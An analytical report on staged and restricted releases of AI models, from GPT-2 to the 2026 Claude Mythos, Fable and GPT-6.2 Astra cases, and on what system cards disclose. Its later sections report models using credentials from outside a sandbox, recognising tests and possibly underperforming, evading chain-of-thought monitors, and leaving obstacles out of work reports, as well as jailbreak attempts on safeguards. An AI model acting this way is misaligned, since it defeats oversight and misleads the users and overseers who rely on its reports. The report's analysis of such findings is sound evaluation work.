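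OpenAI also chose who could examine the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose instead, partly because auditors may worry about losing access if they share unflattering results. OpenAI did publish the Middlebury group's unflattering findings, but with a board, publishing such findings would depend less on the developer's goodwill.

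In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't say how serious these would have to be. In the same post, it announced the release of a larger model and wrote that the evidence on credibility had made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. By November, it knew that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 and that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone, but it still released the full model. It also had favourable findings, so the decision may well have been right. But because OpenAI didn't set a threshold in advance, outsiders can't tell how much the evidence influenced the decision.

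A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered a colleague pointing out in April that the team was "nowhere near" having enough research to make good decisions. Cameron also admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to the final release.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Most of the companies that built similar models held back their larger versions. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule, although AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Shevlane suggests that holding models back was easier for companies than for universities, because companies can stop their researchers from publishing and employ people who worry about policy and bad press.

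Individuals were harder to coordinate. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used computing power worth roughly $43,000, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained the risks of disinformation, but didn't fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, then made a different argument. He thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers should get used to caution before they built more dangerous systems. Leahy changed his mind and didn't publish. (His model also turned out to be much worse than the original.)

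On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University published one. They used $500,000 worth of free computing power, but one of them thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000. In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that let users specify the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy theory forum.

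Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2 after about four to seven months. On this evidence, the earlier stages plausibly met the third condition, but the last one didn't. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the AI community would have a test case of a complete staged release. That is a reason to finish the experiment, but it doesn't reduce misuse of GPT-2.

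OpenAI's limits on access seem to have encouraged some of the replications. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but couldn't get it. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI found OpenAI's offer of access too restricted for their work, and built their own fake-news generator, Grover. So a developer that shares a model with too few researchers may shorten the delay it wants, although each additional partner could leak the model.

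### Caution or publicity

Many academics thought that OpenAI was mainly seeking attention. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaint that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to get into the media. Journalists had been able to try GPT-2 before other researchers, which added to the suspicion. VentureBeat reported a further objection, that scientists without the means to replicate the model couldn't check OpenAI's results. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), OpenAI maintained that the release was an important experiment in how to handle high-stakes research.

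Shevlane's interviews suggest that the worry was real but that OpenAI also wanted attention. Cameron recalled generating fake news about Brexit on his laptop in an airport and being startled by how good it was. People had told him not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. But he described the decision as partly "symbolic", because he wanted researchers to change their publishing habits before the need to do so became urgent. When Google researchers wrote in January 2019 that their new method might generate realistic long articles, OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the debate before others did.

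Shevlane also points out that a new and powerful ability is often enough to bring a laboratory both scientific credit and suspicion of danger. The laboratory can therefore hardly warn about its own work without appearing to boast. Critics can easily dismiss any such warning as publicity, but that charge is little evidence of whether the warning is correct.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

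Rowan Zellers, the Grover paper's lead author, thought that withholding models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers who couldn't study strong text generators would have no defence when attackers built their own. His team argued that the best defence against a generator was the generator itself, and reported that its largest model recognised text from Grover models 92% of the time.

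The case for releasing weights depends partly on whether defenders need them. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector based on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, did better than one based on a version of GPT-2 of similar capacity. They trained it on GPT-2's outputs, which a developer can publish without the weights. But published samples have limits, because a detector trained on text that GPT-2 had produced with one method of choosing words sometimes did no better than chance on text produced with another. The Grover team had wanted to vary this method, as an attacker would, but couldn't do so through OpenAI's interface.

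The other crux is whether defenders can use what they learn. Websites would have to run everything people post through a detector, pay for this and persuade their users to accept it. Models may also eventually imitate human writing too well for any detector to tell the difference. Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing a text generator together with a detector was different from releasing a thousand machine guns together with a thousand bulletproof vests. Zellers agreed that not everyone should have machine guns, but thought that researchers should, so that they could develop better protection. Shevlane replies that this assumes examining the gun would give researchers ideas for a defence. He and Allan Dafoe had examined the question in a 2020 paper, and he considers it far from clear that openly sharing AI research always helps defence more than misuse.

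How much disclosure helps defenders probably depends on the type of harm. Publishing a software flaw can help them a lot because the program's maintainers can fix it, but there is no similar fix for readers who believe fake news.

Developers can also release tools for detecting a model's output before they release the model itself. The Grover team initially released detectors of all sizes but only the smaller generators, and gave the larger generators to researchers who asked by email. Releasing detectors still carries some risk. Grover's detectors were adapted from its generators, so an attacker might have been able to recover a generator from a detector. OpenAI conceded that attackers could use its published detector to practise evading it.

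### Stages behind an API

Solaiman's gradient from fully closed to fully open release includes staged release as a separate level, but it may be more useful to think of staged release as a way of moving along the gradient. Each stage of GPT-2's release permanently put another set of weights on the internet. If OpenAI had found serious misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, it could have withheld the full model, but it couldn't have withdrawn the smaller one.

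The term has since become vaguer. The blog post *Staged release* explains that for models behind an API it means releasing narrowly at first and using that period to find and fix problems. The developer may start with a weaker version, with a small number of users, or without certain functions, such as fine-tuning. It can then widen the release step by step, or reverse a step if something goes wrong.

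This makes the first two conditions easier to meet. The developer can monitor what people ask the model to do, instead of searching forums for hints, and act on what it finds. Rivals can still release first, but replicating a model has become more expensive. GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, cost far more to train than GPT-2.

Shevlane found that GPT-3's API brought in outside researchers more easily than the partnerships for GPT-2 had. But with access only through an API, outsiders can't inspect the weights of even a small version, and they learn about misuse only if the developer tells them.

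A stage behind an API is also reversible only while the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years, so the leak left little time for it.

*Staged release* argued that stages probably added little when each new model was only slightly better than the last, or when a developer already tested its models well and monitored their use. Stages would probably matter more, it argued, once a small advance could enable catastrophic misuse, and OpenAI's restricted launch of GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers now take this possibility seriously. In the paper's view, no developer was doing all the other safety work very well. It tentatively proposed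 releasing frontier models without fine-tuning at first, or giving fuller access only to trusted users or to a group small enough to monitor closely, provided that the developer actually did so.

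## Giving access only to chosen users

A developer can also keep a model's weights to itself and let only some people use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. By the end of June the US government was helping to decide who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. People without access depend on the developer and its chosen users for most of what they know about the model.

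### The parts of controlled access

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and anyone with the right computer can run that file to write essays or sort posts. A developer can let people use the model without giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order. The customer gets the DNA but not the printer, so the laboratory can check each order for dangerous sequences.

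Shevlane thinks that publishing only part of the information works badly for technologies with both good and bad uses, because users know either too little to run the model or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, since its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. Shevlane doesn't count the release of GPT-2 as structured access either, partly because anyone could modify the versions that OpenAI published.

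A developer that lends out the tool can control its use in several ways:

- it vets users, and may give some of them more access than others;
- it limits what the model does, through training, filters or rules;
- it monitors what people ask for;
- it revokes access, by blocking a user or by withdrawing a function from everyone.

Vetting helps most where the same request can be harmless or harmful. A request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from the program's owner as from a thief, but a developer that knows its customers can often tell which of the two is asking. Rules can also vary by use. For GPT-3, OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords), forbade others (spam) and judged the rest case by case (social media posts).

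The developer must also stop users from getting around the controls by copying the model. Keeping the weights secret isn't enough, since a user can train a new model on the original's outputs. Limiting the number of queries slows this down.

One objection is that selective access gives a lot of power to companies with something to sell. Shevlane replies that publishing the weights wouldn't share that power, because each user would be free to use the model as they liked but would have no say over how others used it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set standards for access, or have a central body decide for many developers. This is a good reply to people who want open weights, but it doesn't justify a developer deciding alone, as Anthropic did in April 2026.

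### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to sell to the public. It had never before published a system card for such a model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and had written exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for withholding the model.

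Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

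The terms restricted partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored their use with classifiers, which automatically sorted suspicious requests into three groups: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; risky uses with some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't block requests in any of these groups, because that would have hindered the defenders. Safety therefore depended mostly on Anthropic picking the right partners, and on it noticing and reacting if it had picked the wrong ones.

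In a footnote, Anthropic added that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. The company may deserve credit for going beyond its policy, but outsiders couldn't have used the policy to predict this decision, and can't use it to predict when Anthropic will withhold a model for this reason again.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, would join the project once they met Anthropic's security requirements. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would make the partners' head start short.

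### One model with two sets of safeguards

In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need very robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now robust enough. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the company's first widespread release of a model from this more powerful class.

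The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the first included a requirement that safeguards be both strong and precise. Fable's safeguards were meant to be strong, but Anthropic admitted they weren't precise. It had tuned them to catch a good deal of harmless work so that it could release the model sooner.

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the Glasswing partners. Classifiers in Fable 5 check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its outputs. When they find one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also planned to give some biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

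Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests. They found none in over 1,000 hours. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic therefore also relied on monitoring, and required all customers, including businesses, to let it keep all their traffic with the two models for 30 days.

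Another safeguard limited Fable's usefulness for building frontier language models, and at first users couldn't see when it was active. The first version of Anthropic's system card disclosed the safeguard but stated that it would "not be visible to the user". A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't have known whether the model was incapable or restrained. Outside tests might therefore have underestimated how much the model could speed up AI research, a question that matters a lot for safety. On 11 June, Anthropic recorded in the card's changelog that such requests now went to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards.

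Anthropic kept the split for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. In September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than its general model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all the cyber evaluations in the card. OpenAI put similar limits on GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity features, but it had also placed Astra in a named tier of its framework, so outsiders can ask whether it treats the next model at that tier the same way.

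### The government takes part

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

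The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic believed that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, which was essentially a request for Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, known flaws, and found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law to require a transparent and fair process for doing so.

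Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but experts outside the company were at least as critical. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quoted Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former security chief at Facebook, who thought that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer, and Stamos works for an AI security company, so neither is a disinterested source. The government may also have had evidence that the outside experts hadn't seen, but it didn't show any.

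On 26 June, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. Officials may have trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted classifiers. Anthropic later restored Fable 5 too.

On the same day, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. President Trump had signed an executive order earlier that month on vetting advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary and officials hadn't finished the details. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), the administration approved the roughly 20 customers, and OpenAI hadn't named any of them.

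OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It didn't want such a process to become the "long-term default" and argued, in a statement that Mint quoted, that the process kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. But OpenAI also had its own reasons for releasing the model in phases. It said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and didn't cross the company's own risk threshold, but there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined it with other tools. So its complaint was mainly about who decides. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

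Shevlane had hoped that public standards would make developers' decisions about access more legitimate, but in June the government made those decisions itself before it had such standards.

| Model | Who could use it | Who chose the users | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations; about 150 more invited in June | Anthropic | Cybersecurity work only; monitoring without blocking |
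| Claude Fable 5, 9 June | The public, until the order of 12 June | Nobody | An older model answers requests in risky areas |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June | Glasswing partners; from 26 June a small group | Anthropic, later with government approval | Fewer safeguards than Fable; 30-day retention of traffic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | Roughly 20 customers | OpenAI, with government approval | Limited preview |
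| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber features, September | Vetted users at first | OpenAI | The public version lacked these features |

### Was the danger marketing?

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, like OpenAI's about GPT-2, led some people to suspect the company of seeking publicity. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June launch, mentions observers who suspected Anthropic of trying to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology, although it describes the split between Fable and Mythos as reasonable. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought this had made everyone very worried, but he conceded that there was some truth to it.

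Anthropic stood to gain commercially. By June it was preparing for a possible stock market listing, as TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* noted. Through Glasswing, some of the world's largest companies were using its model. The limits on copying Fable and on using it to build frontier models also protect Anthropic from competitors, whether or not they improve safety.

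If withholding a model clearly lost a company a lot of money, that would be good evidence that it wasn't doing so just for publicity. But a company without enough computing power to serve everyone loses less by serving only a few, and Anthropic may have been in this position. When it launched Fable, it planned to remove the model from its standard subscriptions after two weeks unless it had spare capacity. Tests by people outside the company are better evidence of how dangerous a model is than guesses about the company's motives.

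The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the most important of these. The institute had early access to Mythos and could compare it with earlier models because it had been testing models' cyber skills since 2023. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute's job wasn't to judge Anthropic's motives.

The institute used two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could do before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16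 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the institute couldn't tell how well it would have attacked the industrial part.

A model with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly have succeeded in three of ten attempts. But in May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

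The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, they lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Commentators read the same results differently. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought they supported Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at identifying vulnerabilities. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, thought it was still unclear whether the model posed a fundamental threat. Quinn seems closer to what the institute showed. The institute confirmed that the model was considerably better at attacking than earlier ones, but it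 didn't assess how well the model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, the ability Anthropic had advertised most, or whether a general release would have led to serious harm.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these two abilities separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit flaws, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and some of the scores came from the developers, but Epoch AI considered the jump clear.

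The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities on public record at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. However, Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

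The accusation of marketing is therefore somewhat persuasive for the claims about finding flaws, but much less so for the claims about exploiting them. Epoch AI thought the capabilities were more than hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced everyone to fix software much faster. That is a decent reason to give some people a head start of a few months, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic chose the right people.

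### Outside and inside the programme

People without access could learn about Mythos Preview from the system card, the institute's tests, publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and accounts from people who had used it, but they couldn't rerun the cyber tests. Fable 5 didn't help much, because Opus 4.8 normally answered the cybersecurity questions sent to Fable.

Published results could mislead even careful readers. Epoch AI says that some early benchmarks used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received and about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks. Some people who concluded that the two companies' models were equally good were therefore right about the version tested. According to Anthropic's card, the external cyber test also used "an early snapshot", so its results may have understated what partners could do.

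The partners' accounts are useful but hard to weigh, since Anthropic chose and subsidised them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no new kinds of flaws. For everyone else, the most important term in these users' contracts is probably whether they may publish bad results. The curl maintainer's verdict is valuable partly because he had no apparent reason to please Anthropic.

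Small defenders were the largest group left out. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the total is only 200,000, the roughly 200 organisations in the expanded programme were about one in a thousand. Many others would benefit indirectly because they use software that the partners maintain. Anthropic also sold a security product based on its public models and offered some of its tools to trusted security teams on request. But a small firm with its own code had to use weaker models, and a security company outside the programme had to compete with partners such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

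The programme's restriction to defensive cybersecurity was a problem for academics who wanted to study other things, such as how Mythos Preview deceives people or how it behaves over long tasks. Shevlane had suggested a way to give such researchers access without giving them the weights. A researcher would send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer would run it and return the results. The researcher would still have to trust that the developer ran it on the right model.

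Foreign regulators' access depended first on Anthropic's goodwill and then on the US government's. The launch partners were all American. The British institute got early access and could publish figures that regulators elsewhere could use, but those regulators couldn't choose which questions it studied. The June order, read literally, barred foreign officials as well as foreign customers, so it could have cut off the British institute, which had done the most to check Anthropic's claims.

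Users in these programmes also had to make concessions. Glasswing partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, keep to permitted uses and accept monitoring. To use Mythos 5, they also had to let Anthropic store their traffic, which could reveal unrepaired flaws in their own software. Customers in the GPT-5.6 preview had to let OpenAI tell the government that they were taking part. The public didn't learn the customers' names, so journalists and researchers couldn't ask them what the model had done.

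## What system cards contain and leave out

Most outsiders never get early access to a model, so they rely on the system card the developer publishes with it. OpenAI described its card for GPT-5.6 as "a detailed report of the work we did" to understand and reduce the models' safety risks before deployment. Three sets of documents from autumn 2026 show current practice: OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its lighter version Sol, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and Google's documents for Gemini 4 Argon. All three companies published many test results, including some unflattering ones, but were much less clear about which results would have changed their decisions.

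### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each trained model, a short document describing its intended use and how well it worked for different groups of people. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) calls this proposal the conceptual baseline for such documents. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023. The broader term "system" makes sense because a chatbot's users also depend on the filters and other software around the model.

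Developers have not settled on a common format for model documentation. In the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluations, but often superficially. The largest companies write far more about safety, but each organises its card around its own safety framework, which makes the cards hard to compare.

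### Threshold decisions

The most consequential part of a card is usually the developer's decision about whether the model has reached the capability thresholds in its safety framework.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Meets "High" | Doesn't meet CB-2, Anthropic's second threshold | Google can't rule out that it approaches "Uplift Level 1" for biological information |
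| Cybersecurity | Meets "Critical" | Doesn't meet "Tier 2" | Google can't rule out that it approaches "Uplift Level 1" |
| AI research | Meets "High" for self-improvement | Not met, according to the card; disputed | Google names no research threshold that it might be approaching |

These decisions depend as much on the frameworks as on the models. thezvi reports that Epoch AI's general index of capabilities gave Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly equal scores, and Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos. Yet only OpenAI decided that its model had reached the cybersecurity threshold in question. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires, among other things, that a model can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously". OpenAI's model may be more dangerous, or Anthropic's threshold may be harder to reach.

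In a passage that thezvi quotes, Google wrote that it couldn't rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching several thresholds, including one for evading human oversight. Google added safeguards in response, which is sensible under uncertainty. But its wording would fit a 2% chance as well as a 90% chance, and readers would want to know how likely Google thought this was.

Anthropic also assessed the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) by updating an older argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, had made eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic listed what had changed. According to thezvi, it conceded that the new model had stronger covert capabilities and that this weakened parts of the argument, but it thought the argument had more support than it needed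 and still judged the risk to be low.

Listing the changes saves readers from rereading the whole argument, but thezvi worries that Anthropic will dismiss each change as marginal and keep using the argument after it stops being credible. Readers can guard against this only by adding up the changes across several cards.

### Safeguards

Developers mostly describe their safeguards in outline. Google lists several kinds of filters and monitors for Argon, but thezvi found the details vague and attributed this to trade secrets.

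A number can be hard to interpret on its own. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considered the safeguards as robust as before. The filters may have become more precise, which would fit both claims, or they may have become looser. Readers can't tell which without knowing what share of harmful requests the filters still catch.

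### Behaviour tests

Some tests look at what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. (Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, which is a difference of about four scenarios and could easily be chance.)

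Part of the improvement from 39% to 3.1% may come from better recognition of tests, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and said it also relied on monitoring during training, external tests and studies of the models' internals.

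OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by using more realistic tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it simulated over 54,000 tasks based on its own staff's use of Codex, its programming tool. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same summary disclosed that Astra's monitorability had decreased, meaning that its misbehaviour was harder to detect. Because OpenAI published both findings, readers can see that fewer flags could mean either that the model misbehaved less or that the monitors missed more.

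### External tests and internal use

All three developers had outsiders test their models. For Mythos 5.2, these were METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and Frontier Design. METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released model, so its results don't describe exactly what customers got.

Outside testers sometimes reach different conclusions from the developer. In OpenAI's biological tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had hardly improved on GPT-6 Astra. According to thezvi, the evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements, another evaluator, SecureBio, found both improvements and regressions, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. He suspects that Astra detected that it was being tested and underperformed, but the tests may instead have measured different skills. The disagreement matters because OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare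 for a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold in biology.

The cybersecurity results were similarly mixed. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported an internal test with recently disclosed browser flaws, in which Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet thezvi saw no improvement over GPT-6 Astra in results from the security firm Irregular. A reader who saw only one of these results would overestimate how much the experts agree.

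On internal use, OpenAI said that before letting more staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that can stop the model's tasks. Google assessed how far it had automated AI research at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. Anthropic puts much of this information in its risk reports. The August report has a section on how Anthropic reviews models before internal use and an appendix on how it monitors them.

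### One decision from claim to evidence

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. To help decide whether Mythos 5.2 had reached it, Anthropic had experts work with the model on one of two research scenarios, which apparently served as harmless substitutes for weapons work. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other rare earths. Sixteen experts took part in each scenario, and graders scored their reports.

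The results, which thezvi quotes from the card, pointed in different directions:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 thought so.
- No report so far, with any model, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
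- The model often showed poor judgement. It overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were, and it cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

If participants had 16 hours, or two working days, the first estimate means the model made them seven or eight times faster. The same calculation gives about four times for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic reasonably concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. The model saved experts a lot of time, but it didn't lead them to feasible plans. It also couldn't tell new ideas from old ones, which makes it poorly suited to helping develop novel weapons. thezvi agreed with the decision.

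The evidence has weaknesses, however. The time savings are the opinions of graders and participants, who may be wrong about how long the work would have taken without the model. The teams also had significant technical problems, some not caused by the model, so people with better tools might have got further. The model may also have performed below its ability if it treated the task as a test.

It is also unclear what result would have changed the decision. The estimated time savings almost doubled from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 and the conclusion stayed the same, so this number was apparently not decisive. Readers cannot tell whether savings of 30 days, or one report with a feasibility score of 5, would have been enough. thezvi complained that Anthropic did not specify a figure that would have been, and he doubted that the method would reveal a dangerous model in advance. Readers also cannot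 easily infer the threshold from earlier cards, because Anthropic changed the definition of the threshold in 2026, as the contents of the August risk report show.

Without such a figure, "the threshold was not reached" adds little to the test results. If Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion about a model at 15 days and a model at 30, a reader who knows only the conclusion can't tell the two models apart, although one is considerably more worrying.

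Anthropic could fairly object to a fixed threshold, because with so few participants one lucky team could push the result over it, and because a model could be dangerous in some way that the exercise doesn't measure. But a developer could still commit to a follow-up without deciding in advance that a given result means the model is dangerous. For example, it could promise to run a second exercise with independent graders if any report got a feasibility score of 5. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took a small step in this direction by writing that it would investigate further and become more cautious if it saw "more substantial deterioration" in the most safety-relevant categories. It didn't specify how much deterioration would count as substantial.

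### Admissions against interest

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised the models as "a new standard for professional work". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, has a section called "Blocker Deception". Infobae and thezvi both describe ways in which OpenAI admitted that the new models were worse than GPT-6 Astra:

- Both models were more likely to leave out obstacles they had run into when they reported on their work.
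- Both resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests, after which OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.
- Astra showed more signs of recognising tests.
- Astra was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.
- Both were less useful for permitted cybersecurity work, because OpenAI had made them more restrictive.

The omitted obstacles may matter most to ordinary customers. Someone who reads that a model has finished repairing a program would want to know if the model couldn't run half of the tests.

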